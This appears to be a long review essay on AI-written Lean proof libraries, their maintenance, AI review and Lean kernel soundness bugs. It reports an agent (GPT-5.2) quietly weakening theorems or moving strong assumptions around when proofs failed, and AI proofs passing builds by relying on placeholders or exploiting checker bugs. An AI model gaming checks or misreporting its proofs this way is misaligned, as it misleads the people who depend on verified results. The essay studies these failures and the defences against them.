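The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the Equational Theories Project had already produced a large collection of machine-made proofs. The project settled 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Its Lean files prove about 600,000 of these directly, and the rest follow from them. Automated provers and brute-force searches did almost all of this work, and few of the proofs offer any insight. But people had chosen the laws in advance, and the proofs didn't need new definitions built on top of one another. The project therefore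 supports Kleppmann's claim that proofs are disposable when the statements are fixed. He expects the difficulty to move to the specification.

Definitions are harder to treat this way. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist, passed on an argument from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy that "Math is robust". Mathematicians often get a definition wrong at first and correct it when they notice that the expected theorems don't follow, and AI systems could do the same.

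However, an agent that can't prove an expected theorem could also change the theorem instead of the definition. Shreyas Srinivas described a test in which GPT-5.2 tried to formalise a well-known result in distributed computing, that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement among the remaining computers if messages can take arbitrarily long and one computer may crash. The definitions went well, but the agent then added very strong assumptions to internal lemmas. When Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions to other lemmas or changed definitions. Buzzard asked how anyone could know that the solution wasn't to pay for a better AI. Newer models have since completed much harder projects, but the double-tank proofs drifted in much the same way, so we can't assume that agents will correct themselves.

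### How bad code could compound

Joseph Myers, a Mathlib contributor, doubted the library would be only ten times too long. Each proof might be ten times longer than necessary and use ten times as many lemmas as it needs, and poor organisation might lead agents to write ten slightly different versions of whole theories. If the excess multiplies at every level, a development with n levels is 10ⁿ times too long, or 1,000 times too long with three levels.

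Some early evidence supported this. Markus de Medeiros reported in Buzzard's thread that someone was using AI to port Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs, from Rocq to Lean. The port was about ten times as long as the original. Its first stages looked reasonable, but the later ones, which built on them, were full of huge proof terms. De Medeiros planned to redo the work by hand.

Later figures suggest that such compounding isn't inevitable. In Asher and Pellegrino's comparison, typical proofs in AI-written libraries were a few times longer than those in human-written ones, and repeated theorem statements were about as rare as in Mathlib. But their search for repeats would have missed the slightly different versions that worried Myers.

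Build time was another worry. Anne Baanen pointed out that Mathlib already needed ten dedicated build machines. Buzzard replied that there was a lot of money in the field. Bryan Wang asked what would happen once the library no longer worked on an ordinary mathematician's computer, as is now roughly the case with the Fermat proof. Kontorovich agreed that such a library would reach the limits of the available computers if nobody cleaned it up. He suggested giving the cleanup to other agents, one to shorten proofs, another to find better abstractions, and a third to bring the result up to Mathlib's standards.

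Long proofs may also make the agents worse at their work. Matthew Ballard, a Mathlib maintainer, said that agents do best when their context, the text they are working from, is short and relevant, and that giant proofs fill it with clutter. Asher replied that splitting the work among several agents helps a lot. To repair a broken proof, an agent also has to know what the proof was meant to do, and Soltani Mehrez, who was learning Lean, thought bloated proofs would hide this even from an AI.

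Rémy Degenne pointed out that AI systems were proving theorems about Mathlib's definitions, which have well-designed APIs, and asked how much of that ability would remain if the definitions were careless AI work. Alex Meiburg expected the damage to spread. An agent might define `greatestTwinPrime` by a condition that has nothing to do with twin primes, and the next agent would build on it. Models that see poor definitions in their context are also more likely to write poor ones. Meiburg therefore thought it essential that people at least check that the definitions make sense.

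As a small experiment, Buzzard asked a cheap version of Claude to define connected reductive groups, a basic notion in the Langlands program. It left out the condition that makes a group reductive, and he concluded that AI wasn't ready. People find such definitions difficult too, and Buzzard recalled that schemes and group cohomology had each taken three attempts to get right. Martin Dvořák proposed allowing only theorems about Mathlib's existing definitions, but Jireh Loreaux answered that this wouldn't achieve much.

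The agents that wrote the Fermat proof have since partly answered Degenne by building many layers of theorems on their own definitions. They finished the proof even though those definitions were often too narrow for anyone else to use.

Some people would oppose the idea even if it worked. The mathematician Patrick Massot said that people do pure mathematics for the pleasure of understanding it and building something together, so an AI that wrote a better Mathlib would destroy what made the work worthwhile. Mirek Olšák replied that chess had survived computers that play better than people. Snir Broshi rejected the comparison because chess players can still choose human opponents, while a theorem stays formalised once a machine has formalised it. Filippo Nuccio worried that people would lose their shared knowledge of how to build such a library, which they now gain by getting their work through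 Mathlib's review.

### Freeze, delete, carry forward or repair

The future of an AI-written library also depends on how its maintainers respond when Lean or Mathlib changes. The simplest choice is to stay on the old version.

Palomar does this for individual results. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO launched it in August 2026 as a registry of results proved in Lean. In *Palomar*, a post on the blog What's new, Tao explains that it is surprisingly hard to tell whether a collection of Lean files proves what its authors claim. Someone has to confirm that the proofs pass the check, that they use no extra axioms, and that the formal statements match the informal ones. According to the Lean FRO, Palomar checks a fixed version of the files and publishes the exact statement, the libraries it depends on and the review comments. If an entry mainly wraps another project, the submission template asks for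 that project's exact commit. Authors who update their proof have to submit it again.

*VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026), an earlier and similar registry, proposed checking outside projects automatically and having experts sign off on the statements. It had two entries in February.

A proof frozen on one version of Mathlib can't break. Ralf Stephan asked in the February discussion whether a proof becomes invalid just because Mathlib has a new version, and it doesn't. But two proofs frozen on different versions can't be imported into the same file, so each new project may first have to update the proofs it uses. Freezing therefore suits results that people want to cite much better than results they want to build on.

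Morrison and Johan Commelin had planned a harsher rule in late 2025 for a repository called merely-true, which they hadn't launched by the time of the discussion. thequantummilkman quotes its rules in full. A program would merge any contribution that builds without `sorry` or new axioms, with no human review. Contributors could rewrite or delete one another's files, and the only protection against abuse would be a requirement that every account have an identifiable owner. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would save a copy of the old state, update, and "delete all files which no longer compile!" A program would announce the deletions, and anyone could repair the files and put them back.

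Floris van Doorn, a Mathlib maintainer, called this rule genius. He expected most AI-written files to disappear at every bump, but thought some might survive and people could learn what made them sturdier. He also thought the deleted files would make a good test for repair tools. thequantummilkman would rather replace each broken proof with `sorry` and have an AI try to repair it, because deletion could regularly remove large parts of the library.

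In the Fermat upgrade, the rule would have deleted at least 19% of the proof files. In an ordinary library, the files that import a deleted file would fail as well, so a theorem that depends on thousands of others would lose its proof in almost every upgrade. The rule makes sense only if files import hardly anything from one another, as Van Doorn expected of merely-true's files.

Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs is a refereed collection that opened in 2004, and people update its entries for each new Isabelle release. This keeps the entries usable, but they are separate projects, and Srinivas warned that an AI-written collection of this kind would contain many slightly different definitions of the same concept.

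Ilin's Lean Pool uses agents for similar work. By late November, its project page listed 406 projects with 14.9 million lines, more than four times as many lines as in the September paper. The estimated time to build all of them was about an hour and a half.

Lean Pool also offers a small test of Kontorovich's cleaning agents. These are the changes to the whole library that Ilin measured by building it before and after on the same machine:

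| Change | Lines removed | Build time before | Build time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler proof searches | 511 | 5.3 min | 5.3 min |
| Compression of the whole library | 45,217 | 16.1 min | 15.6 min |
| Shorter proofs from a contributor | 12,515 | 21.8 min | 23.0 min |
| Simpler computational certificates | 513 | 30.2 min | 29.1 min |
| Less expensive proof steps | 54,965 | 28.5 min | 26.8 min |

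The best of these changes saved about 6% of the build time, and one made the build longer. Such general tidying hasn't come close to offsetting the archive's growth, which was the main reason the build went from about 5 minutes to almost half an hour over the same series of changes. Cleaning individual projects sometimes helped more, and one project about quantum computation went from 142 seconds to 86.

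The remaining option is to treat everything as one library and repair it continuously, as Mathlib does. AINTLIB, a number-theory library, uses Claude agents for this. According to its description, one agent coordinates the work, writes tickets and handles version bumps, while others clean up proofs, generalize results or split up long proofs. Tau Ceti does the same on a much larger scale.

### Human roadmaps, AI code and AI review

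People decide what Tau Ceti should contain by writing roadmaps, mostly in prose with a little Lean. Other people review every change to the roadmaps. The subjects include partial differential equations, knot theory and reductive algebraic groups, where Buzzard's experiment had failed. According to Tau Ceti's README, AI systems must write all the mathematical code. People can report problems with it but leave the solution to agents.

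The library is meant for reuse and doesn't aim for Mathlib's clarity. It follows Mathlib's design decisions, so if Mathlib adds its own version of something, Tau Ceti has to adapt. The project won't submit material to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may take and improve any of Tau Ceti's. Its organisers promise to delete material that gets in the way of a student's project, which partly addresses the worry that a quick AI version would take away people's reason to do the work themselves.

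An agent's contribution goes through these steps:

1. The agent picks an item from a roadmap that nobody else has claimed and opens a pull request.
2. Programs build the changed files and run Mathlib's linters on them.
3. AI reviewers judge the pull request against written rubrics and return "approval", "changes requested" or "block".
4. The agent revises its work and can ask for another review.
5. A final round of tests checks the change together with the rest of the library, including which axioms its theorems use, before the merge.

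People write the rubrics, which cover correctness, reuse of existing results, API design, generality, naming and other qualities. They also require the reviewer to look for problems such as statements that don't match the intended mathematics, statements that are true for trivial reasons, and difficulties that the author has only moved somewhere else. Srinivas saw GPT-5.2 do the last of these with its assumptions.

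A pull request may add at most 3,000 lines, remove at most 2,000 and touch at most 2,000 files. A new file may have at most 1,250 lines. These limits keep each review manageable. Tau Ceti also bans pull requests that build on other unmerged ones. If the 3,000-line limit has applied from the start, the library's 6.5 million lines required at least 2,167 pull requests between July and November, or roughly 20 a day. Mathlib's 28 maintainers could hardly have reviewed that many. The size limits don't prevent small but harmful edits, such as the deleted lemmas that APE-Bench's judges overlooked.

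The project has built a system that automatically reviews every pull request, but has switched it off for now. Instead, contributors run the same review program on their own computers, with their own Claude or Codex subscriptions, and can post the results. The program ignores their personal settings so that everyone gets the same kind of review. But an agent that keeps requesting reviews could get an approval by luck, because model verdicts can vary from run to run, as they did in Caldwell's test.

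*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) suggests a compromise between Tau Ceti and Mathlib for a library about inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from a medical scan. People would check that each formal statement matches the mathematics, but nobody would read the proofs. This treats proofs, but not statements, as disposable, much as Meiburg recommended. People would still have a lot to read in a library that grows by tens of thousands of lines a day.

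Tau Ceti's organisers describe definitions written by AI as "a priori, untrustworthy" in their README. They are working on tools to help people check long chains of definitions quickly, and they hope that errors will show up as agents prove more theorems about each definition and connect it to other areas. This hope follows Szegedy's argument, and Tau Ceti adds adversarial reviewers to catch agents that change a theorem to suit a bad definition.

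### Keeping up with Mathlib

Most projects bump occasionally. van Doorn (2024), in *mathlib bump*, planned one or two bumps a month for a large human-written project. Tau Ceti has a program that looks for a newer Mathlib every hour:

1. It finds the newest version of Mathlib that has built successfully and whose compiled files are all available for download.
2. It opens one pull request to move Tau Ceti to that version.
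3. Agents repair whatever breaks. If a session ends early, the program saves the partial repairs for the next one.
4. The target stays the same until the repaired library has passed the full build, the axiom checks and the review.
5. After the merge, the next hourly run picks a new target.

Holding the target fixed is important because Mathlib changes many times a day. If the target moved with each change, new breakages could keep appearing before the agents had fixed the old ones.

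Frequent bumps make each Mathlib change easier to handle, though they don't reduce the number of changes that Tau Ceti has to adapt to. When a bump covers a few hours of Mathlib's history, an agent has only a few commits to search for the cause of an error. Renamed lemmas also cause less trouble, because a library that never falls more than a few days behind gets Mathlib's deprecation warning long before the old name is removed. However, every bump needs a full build and a review, and agents may repair proofs for a change that Mathlib reverses the next day.

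A simple model shows when this method would stop working. Suppose that Mathlib merges r changes an hour. Each bump takes s hours for building and review, plus a hours of repair for every Mathlib change it covers. A bump that covers k changes then takes s + ak hours. By the time it is finished, Mathlib has made

k′ = r(s + ak)

further changes, which the next bump has to cover. If ar < 1, the size of the bumps settles at

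k = rs / (1 − ar).

With invented values of r = 2 and s = 5, bumps settle at 12.5 changes and take a little over six hours if each change needs 0.1 hours of repair. At 0.4 hours per change, they settle at 50 changes and take 25 hours. At 0.5 hours, ar = 1 and each bump covers ten more changes than the last, so the library keeps falling further behind.

This is one way Buzzard's library could collapse even if every proof could still be repaired. As the library grows, each Mathlib change breaks more proofs, which raises a, and the build takes longer, which raises s. Running more agents in parallel can lower a again, if someone pays for them and the repairs don't have to be done in sequence. Tau Ceti's standard program for running agents helps by prioritising maintenance and review over new mathematics, and the organisers discourage contributors from turning these tasks off.

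The bumps are exempt from the limits on added and removed lines. This is reasonable, since one change in Mathlib may affect thousands of proofs, but it means the largest edits in the library can come from repairs, where drift is a known risk. The README lists the full build, the axiom checks and AI review as conditions for merging a bump. It doesn't mention comparing theorem statements before and after, as ProofPatch does. Adding this comparison would be useful because most repairs should leave every statement unchanged.

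### The record so far

The best public evidence that Tau Ceti's updates work is its list of releases on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Between 31 July and 17 October 2026, Tau Ceti published tagged releases for nine versions of Lean, from 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.36.0-rc1. Another snapshot followed on 1 November. The library therefore got through several Lean upgrades while growing to nearly three times the size of Mathlib. These include the move from 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0, which broke about half of Lean Pool's projects.

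The list doesn't show how often bumps happen. There may be many between two tags, and the tag for 4.33.0 is dated ten days after the one for 4.34.0-rc1, so the dates don't reliably show when the main version changed. Tau Ceti hasn't published totals for the number of bumps, the files each one changed, the time agents needed for repairs or the cost. Its pull requests are public, so someone could work out most of these figures, though not the cost, but nobody seems to have done so. Until someone does, there is no way to estimate a and s in the model or tell whether they are rising.

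Tau Ceti also has no published error rate for its reviewers. It keeps their reviews in a public archive, which its *TauCetiProject* page describes as evaluation data, and has prototypes that use people and AI systems to compare different reviews of the same work. Having experts check a sample of approved pull requests would show what the reviewers miss. The closest evidence so far comes from MathlibPR, where an older agent approved nearly everything.

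Ilin reports that Lean Pool's AI reviews cost a median of $0.20 each for 285 early reviews and about $89 each for six later ones by a more thorough system, at API prices. If Tau Ceti paid for one review of each of its pull requests, of which there are at least 2,167, the total would be about $430 at the lower price and $193,000 at the higher one. Most of Lean Pool's reviews ended in approval. The others found problems such as mismatched statements, duplicate definitions and incomplete results, but nobody independently checked whether the verdicts were right. Lean Pool has since redesigned and paused its review service.

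Buzzard assumed steady funding in his question, but Tau Ceti doesn't have it. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code. According to the README, the organisers "don't really have a budget" even for the initial tests and reviews. They hope that large contributors will eventually support all reviewing, with money or with their own models. The README discusses the cost of writing and reviewing new code, but not who would pay for the repairs that a library of this size would still need every day if the large contributors lost interest.

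Other projects have begun to rely on those repairs. In November, Reservoir's *TauCeti* page listed nine packages that depended on the library. They include Tau Ceti's own roadmap, two packages from Hex (a Lean FRO project on computer algebra), Lean Pool, and Epsilon Eridani, a second AI-written library that also builds on Mathlib and a physics library. A change in Mathlib can now break proofs in Tau Ceti, and the repair can break proofs in Epsilon Eridani. Dependent projects are asked to use only Tau Ceti's tagged versions, which have passed a security audit. The Lean FRO plans to keep working until February 2027 on tests that show library authors what a change would break in dependent projects.

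## A soundness bug in Lean, and what a passed check establishes

Tau Ceti's reviewers can concentrate on definitions and statements because they rely on Lean's kernel to reject invalid proofs. A proof assistant is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In July 2026, the month Tau Ceti launched, Lean turned out to be unsound.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof is not evidence against the conjecture, because it exploits a kernel bug that would let someone prove any statement.

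### Two separate faults

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes an error in how the kernel checked certain type definitions. A new type may contain itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that its constructors never used, whatever filled that parameter was left out of the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`, which should be unprovable and from which every statement follows.

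Nobody is likely to do this by accident, because Lean checks the same expression earlier, when it translates the source text. Exploiting the bug takes a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can pass a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura therefore calls it an implementation bug and not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. De Moura's team had a fix an hour later and released it in Lean 4.32.2 the same day. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every earlier version and the trial version 4.33.0-rc1 as affected.

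Trail of Bits' September post *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a different fault, outside the kernel. Lean can either reason from a function's definition or run its compiled code, which is faster. For one function that extracts part of a text, the two methods gave different results when the starting position was extremely large. The result was empty according to the definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The tactic `native_decide` proves statements by running compiled code, so Trail of Bits could prove both results, derive a contradiction and "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

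This second fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, so upgrading to 4.32.2 didn't remove it. Trail of Bits found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and fixed the rest five days later. Both changes are in 4.34.0-rc1.

### Rechecking existing libraries

Neither fault seems to have invalidated a theorem in an existing library. Still, a library checked only by an affected kernel has a weaker guarantee than its maintainers thought, especially if AI agents wrote it, because an agent rewarded for accepted proofs has a reason to look for such bugs. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with a patched kernel.

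Projects that follow Lean's releases do this anyway, because upgrading rebuilds everything with the new kernel. The Fermat proof, for example, moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, and the stable release of 4.33 includes the July fix. A project that stays on an old version avoids breakage but keeps the old kernel. OpenAI's August release of ten mathematical results specified Lean 4.32.0, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), and that version still had the bug.

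Rechecking is much easier than a bump because nobody has to repair the scripts. Lean can export finished proof terms to a file, and a separate checker can read that file without running the original project. A frozen library can therefore be rechecked without being changed, as long as a current checker can still read the older format. The *Lean Kernel Arena*, a site that compares such checkers, lists a time of about 37 minutes for one independent checker to check Mathlib (*Checker "kiota"*).

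A stricter kernel can also make valid, unchanged proofs fail. According to Lean's August release notes (2026), the kernel now rejects numbers that take up more than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit. Few proofs need numbers that large.

### What each defence catches

Lean users have three main defences against a misleading proof, and Anthropic used all of them on the Fermat proof.

An axiom audit lists the assumptions that a theorem rests on. Most Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, one allows arbitrary choices from non-empty types, and one concerns quotients. Using `sorry` or `native_decide` adds an extra axiom to the list. The audit therefore exposes Trail of Bits' short proof, whereas the real one, according to Anthropic, uses only the standard three. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a study in which 19 of 44 AI-written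 proofs that had compiled failed an audit because they relied on a placeholder. But an audit can't detect a kernel bug, because a proof can exploit one without adding any axioms.

The second defence is a program called comparator, which de Moura's slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* describe as a judge for Lean proofs. A trusted challenge file contains the intended statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and a separate file contains the untrusted solution. Comparator builds the solution in isolation, exports its proof terms, and checks that they prove the statement in the challenge file using only permitted axioms. If an agent had changed the meaning of addition to make Fermat's Last Theorem easy, its statement would no longer match the one in the challenge file. Reusing the same challenge file after each upgrade also protects the main theorem from drift.

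Comparator still relies on a kernel, and according to Lean's July 2026 release notes, the Collatz bug could get past Comparator. The third defence is therefore to check proofs with a second kernel as well. The main alternative kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. A false proof then has to exploit a fault in each kernel to pass.

Kumar's proof did this with a version of nanoda that was about a week out of date. That version checked the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the invalid expression in Kumar's proof. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and the current version rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

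Further faults came to light that summer, and AI models helped people find or exploit at least five of the six below:

| Fixed in | Fault | What catches a false proof that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Some definitions could contain undeclared variables | Comparator |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | The kernel skipped an expression in some type definitions | Current nanoda |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | nanoda |
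| 4.33.1 (21 August) | The kernel could fail to recognise a proposition | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda at the time |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | A memory counter could overflow | nanoda |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | A text function behaved differently when compiled | Axiom audit |

The fourth fault is the most worrying because the two main kernels shared it. If Anthropic ran its checks before 21 August, those checks wouldn't have ruled out a proof that exploited the fault. The Fermat proof is very unlikely to exploit it, and a recheck with current versions would settle whether it does.

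lean4lean, the checker in that row, is also part of a longer-term solution. Mario Carneiro wrote it in Lean and is working on a proof that it follows Lean's logic. It had the Collatz bug too, because its treatment of type definitions is a port of the official one. Carneiro's proof doesn't cover that part yet, and de Moura expects that finishing it would have exposed the bug. Lean isn't unusual in having such faults. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

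Two specialists have bet $256 on whether these defences will hold. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max bets that within a year a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers will discuss it, and nobody will find the flaw for at least 48 hours. Max argues that training rewards models for cheating. Thomas, who works at the Mathlib Initiative, expects more bugs but thinks the community would notice a trick sooner, because it can inspect an exported proof in many ways. The Collatz proof supports Thomas's argument, because Lean reports an error if someone writes the proof's invalid definition out as ordinary source code. Thomas acknowledges that a trick hidden in millions of lines would be harder to find.

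### Questions to ask about an AI-written repository

None of these tools can check whether the statement in the challenge file is the one people care about. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard lists questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a result. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one.

Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a statement, but nobody can prove it, so people would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because someone may prove it without noticing the mistake.

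Someone also has to check that the code compiles. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for it until he had seen it compile. He ran the code in a sandbox, since unfamiliar AI-written code could in principle delete a user's files.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also asks whether the build includes the file with the main theorem and whether the proof uses only standard axioms. The build for the Lean translation of CompCert did not include that file at first.

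These questions matter for OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026. Xena counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code. In about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and Buzzard has no reason to expect the other files to fail his tests. In many cases, though, nobody had run them by mid-November.

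Even when the statements match, a Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. Such a mismatch leaves the Lean theorem just as certain, but it means the check gives no assurance about the written argument, which is the version most mathematicians will read and reuse.

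### Definitions that nobody has checked

The classification of finite simple groups shows how much a statement can depend on its definitions. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

In 2026, Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of a theorem stated in Tau Ceti. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 Tau Ceti files. According to Xena, about 5,600 of those lines matter for the statement because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which aren't in Mathlib. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

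This evidence counts against some mistakes but can miss others. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof might still work if a definition were too broad or the list had an extra entry, because every finite simple group would still be on the list. Someone has to rule out such mistakes by reading the definitions or proving more theorems about them, such as theorems giving the size of each sporadic group. Agents keep editing Tau Ceti, so these checks also have to cover later changes.

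Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the same problem in OpenAI's August release. The proofs took up 20.6 MB, 379 times as much as the statements, which took up 55.6 KB. But the twelve statement files introduced 218 definitions of their own, often for concepts that already had standard ones. According to OpenAI's records, agents did the review.

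One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebra built from a group determines the group. Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups in the counterexample failed one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other readers suspected that AI had written it. The Lean statement includes the disputed condition and, according to Kallel and El Louadi, defines it in the standard way. So if the kernel worked correctly, the groups satisfy that condition. Rechecking the proof with a patched kernel could confirm this, and a specialist could judge the file's other definitions. But after four weeks, no specialist had publicly reported reading the 223-line statement.

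The amount of reading varies enormously from one result to another:

| Result | Lean text that determines what the statement means, beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 line |
| Counterexample to Connes's conjecture | 223 lines, with 22 local definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

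Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, since many people have already read and used them. This helps with maintenance too, because a project has fewer definitions of its own to keep consistent with Mathlib. The two authors also want journals to name the person who checked that a formal statement matches the original question.

### The argument that trust comes from readers

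Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis anticipated part of this problem in a 1979 article criticizing program verification. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because people have read its proof, looked for mistakes, simplified it, taught it and used it in other work. They thought proofs about programs could never earn the same trust, because they are so long and tedious that nobody does this.

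In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's October release. With AI, proofs now take almost no effort to produce, but people have no more time to read them than before. They challenge AI companies to pick one interesting result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience.

Their objection about definitions is convincing. They point to Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, which gives 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside, which gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to work out which solids it covers. A proof assistant would have accepted whichever definition of a solid someone gave it.

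The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general version of this point in 1988, and Kallel and El Louadi apply it to mathematics. Suppose someone wants a program to prove that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. The program needs a formal version of Q, say S′, and someone then has to decide whether S′ expresses Q, which is the original problem again. The argument shows that no formal proof can settle whether S expresses Q, but not that only people can judge it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* suggests letting people and agents compare statements with their intended meanings, then rechecking a random sample to see which group makes fewer mistakes.

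DeMillo and Lipton are less convincing about the checkers. They say accepting a Lean proof means trusting the language model's reasoning, but the kernel checks the finished proof however the model found it. They also blame the Collatz failure on blind spots that Lean and nanoda shared, whereas de Moura traced it to two unrelated bugs. The proposition bug that both kernels had in August would have been a better example of a shared blind spot. They cite the papers OpenAI withdrew as evidence that its automated process is fragile, but according to Xena, the three papers had a sign error and came without Lean code, so they support machine checking more than they undermine it.

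They also warn that one undetected false lemma in a central library would let people prove anything. That is true, but a proof doesn't become invalid just because the kernel had a bug. Once someone fixes the bug, rechecking can show which proofs fail, and proofs that never relied on the bug still pass.

### What the older projects suggest

The 1979 argument was about software, so the older verified systems are a good test of it. Hardly anyone can have read all million lines of seL4's proof, but Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 that the verified code hadn't needed fixes for implementation bugs. Some of CompCert's errors were in its formal specifications of processors, and the generated code was correct in those cases.

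The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture had a problem with its statement too. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74%. For a ball of radius r, the proof shows that the filled share is at most

π/√18 + c/r

for some constant c. In 2017 a reader, N. Scharf, pointed out that c could depend on the arrangement, although the intended statement had one constant for all arrangements. The original conjecture still follows, because for any given arrangement c/r shrinks to zero as r grows. But the proof assistant had no way of noticing the difference, and a person found it by reading the statement.

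In these cases, the unread proofs were reliable, and the mistakes were in specifications or statements. That counts against the claim that people must read a proof before relying on it. But it doesn't justify leaving the statements unread. People studied and used the specifications of seL4 and CompCert for years, while the definitions in many AI-written libraries have had no comparable scrutiny.

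Mathematicians also rely partly on machine checking when deciding whether to trust a result. In 2021, Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to validate a proof, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the mathematician Buckmaster held back a result because Lean hadn't verified it yet. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, says he believes Lean-checked claims but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it.

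DeMillo and Lipton have a stronger case about understanding. In their view, an unreadable proof is of little use even if correct, because nobody can learn a technique from it. That matters little to someone who needs a reliable operating system, but a lot to a mathematician who wants to extend the Fermat proof. Readers can also improve and explain a result. On the day in May 2026 when OpenAI announced a counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. They also explained which earlier work its main ideas came from.

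Reuse by AI agents, which Tau Ceti's organisers hope will expose bad definitions, can't fully replace this kind of reading. If a wrong definition never obstructs a proof, agents can use it thousands of times without finding the mistake.
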